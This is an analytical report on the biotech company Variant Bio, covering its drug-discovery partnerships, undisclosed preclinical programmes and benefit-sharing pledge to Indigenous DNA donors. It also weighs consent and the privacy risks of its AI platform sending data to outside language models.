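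In some real deals, the guaranteed part is even smaller. GEN reported that Novo Nordisk agreed to pay the drug company Valo Health $190 million upfront and up to $4.6 billion in milestone payments, so the upfront payment was about 4% of the potential total. GEN also reported that Boehringer's partnership with Ochre Bio on liver disease could be worth up to $1 billion, including at most $35 million in upfront cash and near-term milestones. At 4% of $120 million, Variant Bio's upfront payment would be about $5 million, but this is only a rough guide because both of those deals are far larger.

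The Novo Nordisk deal may bring Variant Bio more money over the next few years than the original Boehringer deal, despite its smaller headline figure, because Novo Nordisk's $50 million excludes milestone payments, while Boehringer's $120 million presumably consists largely of them. But the $50 million is a maximum, and some of it pays for future research. Nature's *Variant Bio and Novo Nordisk*, an industry summary, lists the whole amount as an upfront payment, even though its text gives the terms correctly.

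The Novo Nordisk and Boehringer figures add up to about $170 million, less than the more than $200 million that Variant Bio reports for all its discovery alliances. The other $30 million or so may be Novo Nordisk's option and milestone payments, or come from an unannounced deal. It is unlikely to come from the Evotec deal, in which Variant Bio pays Evotec.

The total is what partners might pay if their projects went well. Variant Bio hasn't disclosed how much it has received, but its donations to communities could help outsiders estimate its revenue. It promises them 4% of the previous year's net revenue, so a donation of $400,000 would imply net revenue of $10 million the year before.

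### What Boehringer's return is worth as evidence

The September extension is the best commercial evidence for the platform so far. Boehringer knows kidney disease well. It co-markets Jardiance, which won approval for chronic kidney disease in 2023, and has another kidney drug, vicadrostat, in phase 3. Its scientists could compare Variant Bio's proposals with what they already knew, and would have a good chance of recognising a misleading signal such as the one at *GATM*. They worked with the company for more than eight months before the extension, and Boehringer would have been unlikely to widen the agreement if the first results had been useless.

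Eight months is long enough to inspect the data, rank genes and run some cell experiments. It's far too short to develop a drug, so Boehringer can't yet know whether any new target works in patients. A company might spend $1 million on an extension to see what it finds, but it would want much better evidence before spending $20 million. Without knowing the terms, outsiders can't tell which amount is closer to Boehringer's commitment.

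Boehringer also buys from many other companies. Weeks before the Variant Bio deal, it offered Rectify Pharmaceuticals up to $448 million to work on a preclinical kidney programme, nearly four times the figure for Variant Bio's target search. In June 2026 Immunai announced a deal with Boehringer, worth up to $15 million and running through 2027, to find immune targets for cancer and autoimmune disease. With its money spread across so many partners, Boehringer presumably expects some of them to disappoint.

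Other companies also win repeat business. Vertex, a US drug company, extended its alliance with a company called Genomics in November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Genomics, Vertex extend drug discovery alliance in $220m deal*. Drug companies evidently want this sort of research, whether or not they think Variant Bio does it better than its competitors.

The deals are even weaker evidence about the agents, because a partner also gets private data and help from experienced geneticists. Novo Nordisk's Zhang thought new targets were more likely "because of the nature of these data". Søren Tullin, who runs Boehringer's research on heart, kidney and metabolic disease, looked forward to "working with Variant's scientists" as well as using the platform. Boehringer might have found the extension worthwhile even if people had done every analysis by hand.

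In a 2026 job advert, Variant Bio cites the Novo Nordisk and Boehringer partnerships as "validating" its strength. They show that two drug companies with relevant expertise thought the offer was worth paying for. A licence payment for a particular target would be better evidence, because the partner would be paying for a result and not just for a search. Variant Bio's press list, whose latest entry is from June 2026, includes no such payment. Its absence is only weak evidence against the company, because these are multi-year projects and companies often keep early progress private.

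Variant Bio also lists the Gates Foundation, which is not a customer for drug targets, as supporting a two-year project to map variation in immune genes. This variation may affect how well vaccines work. The project is evidence that the company can do genetic research around the world, but its findings will be public.

### The four drug programmes

Variant Bio hasn't named the drugs or targets in the four programmes it attributes to the platform, or given a stage for each one. Variant Bio's *Our Pipeline* lists only its priority areas, which are inflammation and immunology, fibrosis, and kidney disease. Scattered remarks give a rough timeline:

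- In June 2023 one programme was in lead optimisation, the stage at which chemists improve a promising compound, according to a company profile by SP-Edge.
- In April 2024 Evotec took on the search for small molecules in the fibrosis programme, with the aim of choosing a drug candidate.
- In January 2025 Fierce Biotech described the company's internal pipeline as preclinical.
- By 2026, according to its media page, Variant Bio had programmes in "advanced stages of preclinical optimization" and was selecting candidates for human trials.

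The last description suggests that the company has chosen at least one candidate or is close to doing so. No candidate appears to have entered human trials. The press list includes no trial start, which a small company would normally announce, if only to attract investors.

Three years from lead optimisation to choosing a candidate wouldn't be unusually slow. But the programme from 2023 may have ended, and it may not be the fibrosis programme, since Evotec was still looking for compounds for that one a year later. If a company reports only how many programmes it has, it can replace a failed one without outsiders noticing.

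The older programmes also can't be evidence for the agents. One was already in lead optimisation two and a half years before the agents launched, so its target must have been chosen even earlier. At most, these programmes are evidence for the data and the earlier analysis tools.

In January 2026 Variant Bio appointed Craig Basson, a physician and geneticist, as president of research and development and chief medical officer. The chief executive, Andrew Farnum, said Basson's experience will be instrumental "as we move our programs into the clinic" (Hunt Scanlon, *Occam Global Fills Senior Post for Variant Bio*, 2026). Basson spent a decade at Novartis, where his teams worked on the cholesterol drug Leqvio and on pelacarsen. Leqvio reduces production of PCSK9 and pelacarsen acts on the product of *LPA*, both targets with strong genetic support. He then held senior posts at Boston Pharmaceuticals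 and at Bitterroot Bio, where he took a drug through phase 1 and into phase 2.

Companies tend to hire people with this background when they expect to run trials, so the appointment suggests that Variant Bio seriously intends to run them. It's a poor guide to timing, though, since the company already described itself as "poised to advance" several programmes toward the clinic in April 2024.

Four programmes are also too few to measure how well the platform chooses targets. If all four reached human trials and each had a 10% chance of approval, there would be a 66% chance that all four failed. If each had a 26% chance, the rate one might hope for with genetic support, that figure would still be 30%. The reasons for a failure could be more informative than the number of failures. A drug that changed its target as intended but did nothing for the disease would be evidence against the target,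 whereas a drug that damaged the liver might have failed only because of its chemistry.

### Rentosertib and evidence from patients

Insilico Medicine already has evidence from patients on rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs become scarred for no known reason. Insilico used AI software to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

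Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported an early phase 2 trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. They mainly checked safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

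Those two groups had only 18 and 17 people. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −11 to +248 millilitres for the difference between them, which narrowly includes no benefit. The result was promising enough to justify a larger trial but couldn't establish that the drug works.

Insilico dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) looks to closely watched drugs like this one for insight into how well AI-assisted development works.

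A good phase 3 result would support TNIK as a target and rentosertib as a drug. It would be little evidence for Inference, which relies on different software and data. But Insilico has named its target, published placebo-controlled results and begun a trial that could prove it wrong, and Variant Bio has done none of these things for its own drugs. If Variant Bio chose a candidate in late 2026, it would still have to complete safety tests and phase 1, so comparable phase 2 results probably wouldn't arrive before about 2029.

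### Competition for drug data

Variant Bio's private data may attract buyers before its drugs do. In late 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* summarised a report in The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are approaching biotech companies for drug data. AIAIAI.FYI labels the story "Reported" rather than "Confirmed", the label it gives some other stories, and cites no second outlet. The same page summarises a CBS News report that Anthropic's stock market prospectus presents drug discovery as a path to growth, which makes the approaches plausible but doesn't confirm them.

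It's also unclear what "drug data" covers. An AI company might want records of which molecules bind to which proteins, or the results of failed experiments, which rarely appear in journals. Genetic data from island populations would help it choose targets but not design molecules. None of the three is publicly known to have approached Variant Bio.

According to the Reuters story in Dawn, Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in 2025 to give biotech companies access to models trained on years of Lilly's research data. Several other drug makers have announced collaborations that share proprietary data for training AI.

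This demand could make Variant Bio's cohorts more valuable, because nobody can simply download the genomes and blood measurements of 1,000 people in French Polynesia. A rival could run its own studies, but it would need money, several years and the agreement of the communities. The $100 million that Variant Bio has spent on data and infrastructure gives a rough idea of the cost.

Private data are worth less when public data lead to the same target, as public data largely did in explaining the *GATM* signal. The terms of participants' consent may also rule out some uses, such as training another company's models.

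Selling data for training would also be commercially risky, because the seller can't easily take back a dataset once a model has been trained on it. Variant Bio might be paid once and then lose its advantage. Letting partners query the data through the platform avoids this, since Variant Bio keeps the data and can charge for access again.

The AI companies are potential competitors as well as suppliers. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in San Francisco in the spring of 2026. According to the summary of The Information's report, it also wants to sell its Claude Science product to the same biotech companies it asks for data. Variant Bio's platform connects to Claude and ChatGPT, so its customers may already be paying companies that could offer a rival service.

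Variant Bio could measure how much its private data add by running the same agents on the same diseases twice, once with all the data and once with only the public data. Its laboratory could then test the targets from both runs without knowing which run each came from. If the run with private data produced more confirmed targets, the company would have a much stronger case for charging for access.

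## Consent, privacy and payment to the people who gave DNA

Variant Bio's private data come from people who gave their DNA and health information in places such as French Polynesia, Madagascar and South Africa. In return, the company has promised their communities a share of its revenue and equity value, and affordable access to medicines it develops from the research.

International law doesn't require these promises to share benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, the main agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, excludes human DNA, as Mc Cartney, Hartman Scholz and colleagues (2024) note in *Benefit sharing by design*. *An evaluation of the ethical-regulatory practices for genomic data sharing*, a 2026 review of three Ugandan research institutions, found that none of their data-sharing agreements mentioned benefit sharing.

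### What the company has pledged

Variant Bio's *Benefit-Sharing Pledge* (2024) contains four promises:

- Short-term funding. The company gives 10% of each study's budget, up to $100,000 per project, once it has received all the samples.
- Revenue. In the first half of each year, it donates 4% of the previous year's "Total Net Revenue".
- Equity. If another company buys Variant Bio, or it lists on a stock market, it makes a final payment based on 4% of its shares. The yearly donations then stop.
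- Medicines. It will use "reasonable best efforts" to offer its products at an affordable price to the populations whose participation first led to them.

The money goes to non-profit or government organisations that serve the communities, not to individual participants.

"Total Net Revenue" includes sales of the company's own products, licences to sell them, and payments for access to findings from the communities' samples. It excludes money that a partner provides for research. The Novo Nordisk deal's $50 million maximum combines an upfront payment with research funding. The communities' 4% share would be $2 million if Variant Bio received the full amount and all of it counted, but less if only the upfront payment counted.

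The New York Times covered the deal in January 2025, in a report that People Daily's *US biotech firm mulls sharing of revenue with donors of genes* largely reprints. It reported that communities in nine countries or territories would share the money. The table assumes an equal split between the nine, and the two smaller amounts are invented:

| Amount that counts as revenue | Communities' 4% | Share for each of the nine |
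|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | $222,000 |
| $20 million | $800,000 | $89,000 |
| $5 million | $200,000 | $22,000 |

The pledge has no formula for dividing the money. Under it, the company works with its research partners or the communities each year to choose one or two organisations per partner to receive grants. *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing* (Riddle, Sterling and colleagues, 2026) describes an equal division among communities, in a passage based on information from collaborators. An equal split would give no extra money to the community whose DNA led to a drug. That seems reasonable, since luck largely determines which population has a useful variant.

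Variant Bio wrote in the launch release that revenue from Inference is subject to the pledge. But a platform fee may pay for software and public data as well as findings from the communities' samples, and the company's board decides how much of such a fee counts toward the pledge. If a partner paid $1 million and the board attributed 30% of it to the samples, the communities would get $12,000 instead of $40,000.

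The value of the equity promise also depends on how much investors are entitled to receive first, because the company calculates the communities' payment from what remains. If investors could take back the $130 million they put in and then share in the rest, a sale for $500 million would leave $370 million, and the communities' 4% would be $14.8 million. A sale for $100 million would leave them nothing.

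*US drug company shares profits with indigenous gene-donors*, in Medical Brief, reports that the New York Times compared the 4% to the royalties universities receive on their patents. According to Riddle and colleagues, companies that use DNA sequences from nature are expected to contribute 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue to the Cali Fund, a voluntary international fund. Variant Bio's 4% is 40 times the fund's revenue rate, but it applies to a narrower definition of revenue.

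Variant Bio had no revenue to share until 2025. Its head of ethics, Sarah LeBaron von Baeyer, said in Wits University's *Academic-industry partnership co-creates a new model for sharing the benefits* (April 2026) that the company would distribute 4% of its 2025 revenue "in the next few months". The company doesn't appear to have announced the amount or confirmed that it has paid.

### Exclusions and enforcement

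If the parties explicitly agree that a project is a pilot, it gets short-term funding but no share of revenue and no promise of affordable medicines. A pilot can have up to 1,500 participants, more than the company's gout cohort in French Polynesia. Variant Bio describes its Madagascar study as a pilot, so the three villages involved may never qualify for a share of revenue.

The affordable-medicines promise also excludes drugs that a partner develops in its own programme. If Novo Nordisk made an obesity drug from a target that Variant Bio had found, the promise wouldn't cover it. This is a large gap because Variant Bio's platform business is helping other companies find targets.

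The pledge sets no price, or formula for setting one, for Variant Bio's own drugs. It covers products that the company itself "develops and brings to market", but small biotech companies often license or sell a drug before that stage. The pledge doesn't make clear whether a buyer would have to honor it.

In a 2021 discussion transcribed in ELSIhub's *Benefit-sharing and Pharmaceutical Development in Africa*, Nchangwi Munung, who studies benefit sharing at the University of Cape Town, said Variant Bio hadn't addressed how communities would get the resulting medicines. She argued that if they couldn't get them, water tanks wouldn't close the gap between those who benefit from genomics and those who don't. The current pledge partly addresses her concern, but it doesn't cover partners' drugs.

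Munung praised the company for sharing revenue instead of profit, since a biotech company can operate for many years without a profit. The moderator, bioethicist Jantina de Vries, had described revenue as income before expenses. The 2024 definition of revenue is less generous because it allows deductions for some costs.

Variant Bio interprets the pledge itself and promises to resolve questions "in good faith", consulting its board or a benefit-sharing committee when relevant. It will create that committee only when a year's donation reaches $5 million, which would require $125 million of qualifying revenue. The members will be company representatives and "relevant experts", with no seats reserved for communities. The pledge doesn't provide for an outside audit or independent arbitration.

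According to de Vries, contracts with the communities also contain the percentages. These could make the promises enforceable, but the company doesn't appear to have published them. The pledge refers to agreements with research partners, which may be universities or hospitals. A community that hasn't signed the contract may have to rely on the partner to enforce it. *Biobanking across Africa*, a 2026 article on trust in African biobanks, recommends making the community a party to a binding agreement before researchers collect any samples.

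### Spending in Madagascar

Most accounts of how Variant Bio has spent its short-term funding come from the company or its research partners. The main paper on Madagascar is *Why community consultation matters in genomic research benefit-sharing models* (LeBaron von Baeyer, Crocker and colleagues, 2024). Five of its 11 authors, including the chief executive, list Variant Bio as an employer or affiliation, and three are from the University of Antananarivo, the company's partner in the study.

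The partners met community leaders and residents in three regions between December 2020 and February 2021, according to Riddle and colleagues. Clean water, sanitation and school buildings were common priorities. During sample collection, 257 participants then filled in an exit survey about how to spend the money.

The company paid to rebuild a water pump in one village and to supply roofing materials for schools in two others. It also funded laboratory equipment and student training at the university. The village projects match the priorities residents had named, which suggests the consultation influenced the spending. The published descriptions don't establish whether the pump still works or how many people use it.

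### Spending in South Africa

Variant Bio fully funded two studies with the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), one on gene activity in blood and one on kidney disease. In the semi-rural areas of Agincourt and DIMAMO, researchers worked through existing community advisory boards and consulted traditional leaders, village representatives and education authorities. Soweto has no equivalent traditional leadership, so researchers consulted participants and ward-level groups. They also vetted non-profits that people there nominated.

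In Agincourt, money from both studies bought 55 water tanks for 31 villages. A later phase provided about $73,000 for equipment such as generators, projectors and printers at 65 schools, or about $1,100 per school. According to Variant Bio's *Benefit-Sharing Programs*, the company also helped renovate a school for children with disabilities in Limpopo, bought supplies for a home for older people in Soweto, and gave a children's centre a ride-on mower.

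At the 2021 forum, Michèle Ramsay, who led the blood study at Wits, said the plan was for each village to get a 5,000-litre water tank for weddings, funerals and other large gatherings. The local chief would store it and the municipality would fill it. By 2026, Wits University was saying the tanks were for community and school use. This change may have spread the benefit more widely, but the tanks still need water and maintenance.

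At one meeting, community members worried that corruption might stop the money from reaching people who had contributed to the study. They agreed to manage the money through the community offices of a long-running health survey. The researchers also had trouble buying and installing equipment, planning for maintenance, and balancing competing priorities. They had to deal with unequal power between men and women when decisions were made. The university's accounts don't give enough detail to tell how serious any of these problems became.

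Another concern is that money for a community could pressure people into giving DNA. At the $100,000 cap, a study of 600 people would bring in about $167 per participant. Ramsay argued the amount was too small to be an incentive, calling it "a token in many ways". But she had earlier said it could make a real difference, and she said many of the people in her studies were poor and had very high unemployment.

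The timing of the payment adds to this concern, because Variant Bio pays only after it has all the samples, which gives a local leader who wants a water tank a reason to encourage neighbours to take part. Wits University's *A blueprint for ethical benefit sharing*, a July 2026 account of the same work, acknowledges the risk of undue influence and recommends discussing benefits before recruitment begins. The company could reduce the pressure further by paying a fixed amount in advance, whether or not people enrol.

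### What outsiders think

The New York Times report is the main independent account of the company's approach. ASCP's *Variant Bio To Share Revenues With Indigenous Communities That Offered Genetic Data* (2025) names Borrell as the report's author. Among the experts the report quotes, the geneticist Keolu Fox was an early adviser to Variant Bio, and the gout researcher Tony Merriman has collaborated with the company on two projects. Krystal Tsosie, a geneticist and bioethicist at Arizona State University who appears to be independent, said Variant Bio was the only company she knew of that explicitly made benefit sharing part of its mission.

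Tsosie was praising the company's aims, so her comment isn't evidence that the payments work well. The report gives one example of a health benefit that didn't require a new drug. In French Polynesia, Variant Bio concluded from its research that the population had no elevated risk of a fatal reaction to a gout medicine, and this finding encouraged wider access to the medicine.

De Vries told the 2021 forum that she worried about exploitation at first but grew more interested as she thought about the proposal. In her view, researchers often have little to offer poor communities beyond a promise of better healthcare in the future. Munung was broadly positive too, but warned that people might come to expect research institutions to provide basic services. She also found it unclear whether Variant Bio saw the payments as charity or as something it owed the communities.

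### What people have consented to

Researchers have sometimes used DNA for purposes that donors never agreed to. *Connecting biospecimens and data*, a 2026 review, gives the example of the Havasupai Tribe in the United States. Researchers collected members' blood to study diabetes, and others later used it to study schizophrenia and the history of human migration. The tribe eventually reached a settlement. Usborne reported in the New Zealand Herald that some scientists disliked the implication that they would need new consent for each new area of research. One asked whether they would have to build a massive database of people's wishes.

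Inference raises a similar question, because a person might join a study of gout and an agent might later use the results to look for obesity targets. Variant Bio promoted this kind of reuse when it described its trait-prediction models on its older product page.

What the consent form permits probably matters more than whether an AI agent or a scientist does the analysis. If participants agreed to commercial research on any disease, an agent that runs a colocalisation test is doing something a scientist could already do by hand. If they agreed only to gout research, neither should use their data to find obesity targets. But additional searches take much less work with agents, so data could be used for many more purposes than participants expected. If the LLM runs on another company's servers, information may also go to an organisation not named in the consent form.

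Variant Bio's *Ethical Approach* describes an independent Ethics Advisory Board of Indigenous community members, bioethicists and genetic counsellors, which advises on every project. Neither the page nor the pledge discusses AI. Riddle and colleagues report that another biotech company, Basecamp Research, has agreements that provide for royalties when it uses DNA sequences to train AI models. Those sequences come from environmental samples, but a contract about human DNA could include a similar term.

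### Community consent and control of data

Individual consent may not be enough, because a person's DNA also contains information about their relatives and wider community. *Rights, interests and expectations* (Hudson, 2020) explains that research on ancestry can affect beliefs, cultural histories and claims to land. Variant Bio's work on how people settled the Pacific is this kind of research. Some Indigenous communities also doubt that university ethics committees will make sure researchers consult those communities properly.

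Commercial use of genetic data has caused disputes in the Pacific before. US researchers once applied to patent a test for obesity risk based on studies in Samoa, without naming their Samoan collaborators as inventors. They later abandoned the application and said they had always intended to share benefits. When Variant Bio's founders visited New Zealand in 2019, Māori and other Pacific people raised this case with them. Stephane Castel promised that the company would patent drugs but not genes.

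Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control how others collect, use and share data about them. Riddle and colleagues argue that communities should be able to refuse, change their minds or renegotiate as a project develops, and should have independent lawyers when they sign contracts. They give the example of the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot of special importance to the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu. Anyone who wants the birds' genetic data must explain how they have worked with Māori and how the research will help conservation.

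Variant Bio's pledge gives communities a role in choosing who receives the money, but no say over which drug companies can query the data or for which diseases. Munung called the company's model a form of power-sharing, but under the published terms communities share power mainly over spending. The unpublished contracts may give them more control.

One rule in the pledge could discourage people from withdrawing. A population qualifies for payments only while Variant Bio keeps the right to use at least 80% of its samples. If 201 people in a study of 1,000 withdrew their samples, the whole population would stop qualifying, though the other 799 people's data could still be useful to the company. Samples also stop counting if their genetic sequences become public, so a community that published its own genomes could lose its share.

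### Individual records and summary statistics

An individual record might show that participant 417 is a 52-year-old woman from a certain village who has gout, weighs 81 kilograms, and has one C and one T at a particular variant. Summary statistics cover the whole group and might show that 2% of the group's copies of that piece of DNA carry the T, and that each T is associated with slightly more urate in the blood.

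Removing a name doesn't make an individual record anonymous. A whole genome is practically unique, so anyone with another sample of the woman's DNA could match it to her record. A sample from a close relative could also narrow the search. In a small village, her age and illness might be enough to identify her. Whoever identifies her can then look for inherited disease risks that her children may share.

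Summary statistics are much safer, but someone who already has a person's genetic data may be able to work out whether that person took part in a study. Each participant slightly changes the group's variant frequencies:

| Participants | Change from one extra copy of a T |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.25 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 500,000 | 0.0001 percentage points |

A single change this small reveals very little. But if the study's frequencies are shifted towards the person's DNA across many thousands of variants, the person probably took part. This could reveal their diagnosis if everyone in the study had the same disease, as in Variant Bio's ALS project in India. The risk is greater for small cohorts than for large biobanks.

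Very rare variants create another risk. If only one participant carries a variant, its estimated effect on weight is roughly the difference between that person's weight and the average. A neighbour who knew which family carried the variant might learn something about that person's health. Researchers can prevent this by leaving out variants with very few carriers.

Summary statistics can also reveal information about a whole community. For example, a finding that a harmful variant is common on one island could affect how others treat people from there, including those who never joined the study. Variant Bio promises to protect participants' privacy individually and as a group, but group privacy is hard to protect when the purpose of a study is to publish what is unusual about a population. This is another reason to involve the community before publication.

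### What could pass to Claude or ChatGPT

Variant Bio stated on its older product page, online in October 2025, that "individual-level data are not used to train LLMs" and that it ran all its models on infrastructure it controlled. The statement about training doesn't cover summary statistics, or models other than LLMs, such as VB-Predict, which presumably learns from individual participants' traits and blood measurements.

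Partners can now also use Inference through the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps. The LLMs behind those apps normally run on infrastructure that Anthropic, OpenAI or their cloud suppliers operate, so the older claim about infrastructure doesn't hold for that work. The January 2026 release doesn't repeat the claim or explain how it has changed.

Through the Model Context Protocol, the application receives whatever results the platform's tools return. The information could include:

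| Information | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist's question | Whether gene X is a target for kidney disease | Reveals the partner's research plans |
| Summary statistics | A variant's frequency and effect in a cohort | Usually low, but higher for small cohorts and rare variants |
| A partner's uploaded results | An unpublished GWAS | Reveals commercial secrets |
| Individual records | One participant's DNA and blood measurements | Could identify the participant and relatives |

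An agent doesn't need individual records to look up a gene or run a colocalisation test, so a well-designed system would prevent the LLM from accessing them. Variant Bio's system may do this, but the company's release doesn't describe which data the tools can return.

Data can be sent to an outside model without being used for training. The AI company could process a question and its results and keep them for a limited time. What it may keep or reuse depends on its contract with the customer. Variant Bio hasn't said whether it requires partners to use accounts with particular privacy terms, or whether participants' consent allows their information to go to an outside AI provider.

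Variant Bio could reduce the risks by returning only summary statistics, leaving out variants with few carriers and recording every request. For the most sensitive work, partners could use an LLM on infrastructure that the company controls, an option it described before the launch.

### Data that partners upload

Variant Bio says a "robust permission system" keeps the data that partners upload to Inference private and secure, but the company gives no details. At a minimum, such a system would need to stop one partner's agent from reading another partner's files. It would also need rules for what Variant Bio's own scientists can see, since the company develops drugs and could benefit from a partner's unpublished findings.

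Blocking access to uploaded files might not keep their findings private if Variant Bio also used the files to train its shared tools. Suppose a partner uploaded an unpublished study linking gene X to kidney disease, and the company added it to VB-Atlas's training data. Gene X's embedding would move closer to those of known kidney genes. A competitor searching for genes similar to those might then find X without opening the partner's study. The company hasn't said whether it excludes uploaded data from training. Its benefit-sharing pledge covers the people whose DNA is in those uploads only if their samples came through one of Variant Bio's own research partnerships.
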